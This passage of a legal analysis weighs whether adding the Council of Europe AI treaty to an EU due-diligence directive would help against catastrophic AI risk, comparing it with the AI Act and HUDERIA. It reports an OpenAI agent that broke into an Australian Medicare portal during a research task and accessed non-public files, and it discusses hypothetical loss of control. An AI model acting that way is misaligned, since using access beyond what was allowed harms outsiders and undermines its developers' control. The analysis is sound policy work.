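The preamble encourages parties to consider "wider risks and impacts", such as those to health, the environment and employment. The list is open-ended, so it could include catastrophe, but a preamble creates no duty. The explanatory report also names the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, as an inspiration for the negotiations. The treaty's articles do not include that warning. As examples of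 serious risks, the explanatory report mentions discrimination, damage to democratic processes, loss of dignity or autonomy, and repression by states.

### How HUDERIA grades severity

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method, is meant to help governments and companies with this kind of work. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides severity into scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility (how far those people can return to their earlier situation). Users assess these separately from probability. The directive's definition of severity is almost the same.

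The methodology sets no fixed grades of severity, so it has no catastrophic level. Users may build a risk matrix, calculate a score or rely on judgement. One developer could create a separate category for mass death, while another could rate both an unfair dismissal and a pandemic as "high".

Earlier versions were more definite. The Alan Turing Institute's original proposal included a top grade of "catastrophic" harm, although this grade covered violations of the right to life in general, not only mass death. A later Council of Europe draft still contained a mechanism for combining scale, scope and likelihood. The final text only suggests that users consider including such a mechanism. For human rights, it recommends taking account of grave harms that affect few people and slight harms that affect many. This recommendation does not seem to have been written with harms that are both grave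 and widespread in mind, although they matter more.

A team that took some of HUDERIA's prompts seriously might still well think of a catastrophic scenario. These prompts have users consider whether people might misuse the system, whether its effects could build up and reach people in the future, and whether to build it at all. But HUDERIA is not binding, and the Council of Europe states that it is not an aid to interpreting the treaty, so listing the treaty would not bring HUDERIA into the directive.

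### Research, national security and defence

The treaty does not apply to research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer releases a system, its design and development should in principle comply as well, according to the explanatory report.

This exclusion matters because a model can be dangerous before release. Someone might steal it, or it might act in ways its developer did not expect. The exception to the exclusion covers some of these dangers. Testing an agent's hacking skills on a live internet connection could clearly hurt outsiders, but the exclusion probably applies to the same test on a sealed network, as long as the network stays sealed.

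A party also does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, though it must still respect international law. The treaty excludes national defence, so it would not cover an AI system that advised generals on the use of nuclear weapons. If a company sells the same model to an intelligence service and to the public, the treaty still covers its sales to the public.

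The directive has no general exclusion for research or for a defence company's own operations, so it is already broader than the treaty in this respect. If a company argued that listing the treaty would also bring in its exclusions, the argument should fail, because Article 22 of the treaty allows wider protection and the right to life has its own entry in the annex.

### A released model that helps someone cause mass deaths

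The table sets out three cases, with the likely effect of each law.

| Case | Directive without the treaty | AI Act | What listing the treaty would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model helps someone cause mass deaths | Applies if harm from a product's use counts | Applies | Almost nothing |
| An agent acts outside its developer's control before release | Applies if a listed right is at risk | Applies in part | An argument for safer testing |
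| A small chance of human extinction | Probably applies, but the risk could rank low | Applies, as loss of control | Almost nothing |

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a small group uses the model to design and release a pathogen that kills 200,000 people.

If harm from a product's use counts as an impact of the developer's own operations, the directive required the developer to consider this danger before release. The developer might have had to remove dangerous biological information from the training data, let outside experts test the model, or offer the model only through its own servers. Afterwards, an authority could fine the developer, and families could sue where national law allows it. But the directive defines a remedy as restoring people as closely as possible to their earlier situation, which can't be done for those who died.

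The AI Act's rules are clearer. Biological attacks are one of the four risks that developers must address under the code of practice, whether or not a court would count an attack as an impact of the developer's operations. The Commission can also restrict a model before it has contributed to any deaths.

If the treaty were listed, an authority could cite Article 16 to argue that the developer should have tested the model before first use. The AI Act already required the developer to do that, in much more detail. The argument might help against the developer of a specialised protein-design tool, because the rules on systemic risk cover only general-purpose models. Even then, the authority would rely mainly on the right to life.

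### An agent that acts outside its developer's control before release

Something like this has already happened on a small scale. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server run its instructions without a private account or password. The agent was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026) and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

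Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. It has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Officials took another five days to inform the national cybersecurity agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts to trace the delays and worries in Canberra. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems and that the prime minister called the incident unacceptable.

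If the directive had applied in June, it would have covered OpenAI's own testing, even outside the EU, provided OpenAI was large enough. It is less clear which right was at stake. If the files contained information about individuals, it was privacy, but if they contained only statistics, the breach itself may not have abused anyone's rights. OpenAI would still have had to consider what the agent might do next. An agent that can break into a statistics portal might also be able to break into a hospital's network, which would threaten lives.

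The directive would have done little about the delay, because it does not require companies to report incidents promptly. They publish a statement once a year.

The AI Act has better reporting rules but is less certain to apply. It generally excludes research and testing before a model or system reaches the market. The code of practice extends risk assessment to the development of models that a company plans to release, but a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the Act. Where the code applies, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI has signed the code, so if the breach was serious enough and the Act covered the agent's model, OpenAI should have told the AI Office by late August. The rule would not have required it to tell Australia.

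The treaty's exception for risky testing fits this case quite well, because the agent evidently could affect outsiders. Article 25(2) also provides for parties to exchange information about risks that arise in research and in the private sector. But the exchange takes place between governments, and Australia, which helped negotiate the treaty, has not signed it.

Listing would therefore mainly help establish what counts as an adequate precaution. An authority could cite Article 16 to argue that OpenAI should have assessed the agent before connecting it to the internet. The directive's duty to prevent harm already supports that argument, but the treaty would strengthen it slightly. The Australian government would not have received earlier notice under either text.

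### A small chance of human extinction

Suppose a developer estimates that its next model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping human control and killing everyone. With a world population of about 8 billion, that amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths. Yet there is no identifiable victim today, and most likely there will never be one.

The directive covers *potential* impacts on people who *may* be affected, so a company's duty does not depend on a victim coming forward. The company might still argue that such a remote danger cannot involve anyone's right to life, citing a 1993 decision of the UN Human Rights Committee. The Committee rejected a complaint by thousands of Dutch citizens about a plan to station nuclear cruise missiles in the Netherlands, holding that they were not victims because no violation of their right to life had occurred or was imminent. But that decision was about who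 may complain to the Committee.

A large developer also could not easily call the danger unforeseeable. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Enforcement is the weaker part. The developer could rank the risk low because it is unlikely, and an authority can take interim measures only if severe and irreparable harm is "imminent". Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, so nobody could bring them if a catastrophe killed everyone. The developer also could not consult everyone alive, but Article 13(4) requires it to consult experts when it cannot consult the people affected.

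Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, which some philosophers consider the greatest part of the loss. The directive does not count this loss, because a company cannot abuse the rights of people who never exist. HUDERIA refers to people in the future, but only those who will live with a system's effects. This omission may not matter much in practice, because 8 billion deaths would already put the harm at the top of any scale of severity.

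The AI Act fits this case best. Under the code of practice, loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The developer has to estimate the probability and severity of that outcome, even if there is no victim. But the developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, and the code does not specify what chance of extinction would be too high.

Article 16 of the treaty also covers severity and probability, but it sets no limit either. Its paragraph on moratoria would not help much if the danger came from training the model rather than from a particular use.

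The directive has a gap where people permanently lose control of their societies to AI but nobody dies, and listing the treaty would not close it. The right to life would not apply. Someone could try to use the residual clause to bring in Article 25 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects citizens' right to take part in public affairs, but the developer would reply that only a state can deny this right. The treaty is closer to the subject. It has articles on democratic institutions and individual autonomy, and its explanatory report mentions "built-in operational constraints" that a system cannot override. But the directive protects people against abuses of human rights, and the treaty turns none of this into a right that a company could abuse.

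### Whether listing would duplicate the AI Act

In Article 3 of its decision to conclude the treaty, the Council of the European Union provides for implementation "exclusively through" the AI Act "and other relevant Union acquis, where applicable" (the *acquis* is the existing body of EU law). An opponent of listing could argue that "exclusively" rules out adding the treaty to the annex.

That argument is weak because the directive is part of EU law, and the decision names other relevant laws only as examples. The word "exclusively" is probably there to stop 27 member states from each implementing the treaty in their own way. The decision also could not prevent the Parliament and the Council from passing a later law that cited the treaty.

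Duplication is a better policy argument. The EU uses the AI Act to turn the treaty's general principles into duties for companies. If a developer complies with the Act, an authority would struggle to explain why those principles require more of it than the detailed law that implements them. The developer might even cite the treaty's listing in its defence, arguing that complying with the Act is enough to satisfy the directive on AI. The authority could answer that a more specific law overrides the directive only where the two conflict. But listing the treaty would have created a dispute that does not arise under the right to life today.

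The directive can do things that the AI Act does not. It covers a large developer's products outside the EU and research that never leads to a release. It also involves national authorities, which could help if a 36-person unit in Brussels cannot keep up. These benefits all come from the directive and the rights already in its annex, so they are not reasons to add the treaty.

### What supporters could still hope for

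Supporters might value listing the treaty as a signal to the authorities that enforce the directive, which will mostly deal with mines, farms and factories. Naming an AI treaty in the annex would give those authorities a reason to hire people who understand AI, and would give company boards a reason to discuss it.

This is plausible, but the signal would mostly be about other problems. The treaty has articles on equality, privacy and transparency, and its explanatory report discusses recruitment, welfare benefits and disinformation. These are important, but a developer could focus entirely on them and never test whether its model helps with biological weapons. The Commission could send a clearer signal by including an example of a catastrophic risk in its guidelines.

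The treaty could also help authorities interpret the directive, which requires companies to take "appropriate measures" against harm but does not explain what these are for an AI system. Article 16 of the treaty would support reading the phrase to include testing before first use, testing again after major changes, and continuous monitoring. This would improve on the directive's routine reviews, which can be five years apart. However, authorities can already consult the AI Act's code of practice to see what a careful developer does, and the code is far more precise about catastrophic risks.

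The best argument for listing the treaty is that it could make a later protocol easier to list. The treaty's preamble anticipates "further instruments" on specific issues. The parties could one day adopt a protocol prohibiting the release of models above a stated level of risk, a rule that a company could clearly break. If the AI treaty were already in the annex, the Commission could argue much more easily that the protocol covered "the same subject matter" as a listed instrument and that the Council of Europe was a relevant forum.

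The Commission still could not add the protocol to the annex until all 27 member states had ratified it. That might be more likely than with the treaty, because a protocol that went well beyond existing EU law might need the member states as parties. But the AI Act already regulates systemic risk, so the EU could again claim that only it may join.

An amendment to the treaty itself would be easier to bring into the annex. Once the treaty was listed, the Commission could update the reference under point (b) of its power, which has no ratification condition. But every party would first have to accept the amendment, including any that had joined because the treaty required so little of private companies. If the parties agreed on strict rules against catastrophe, the EU's legislators could list the treaty and those rules together, even if they hadn't already listed the treaty.
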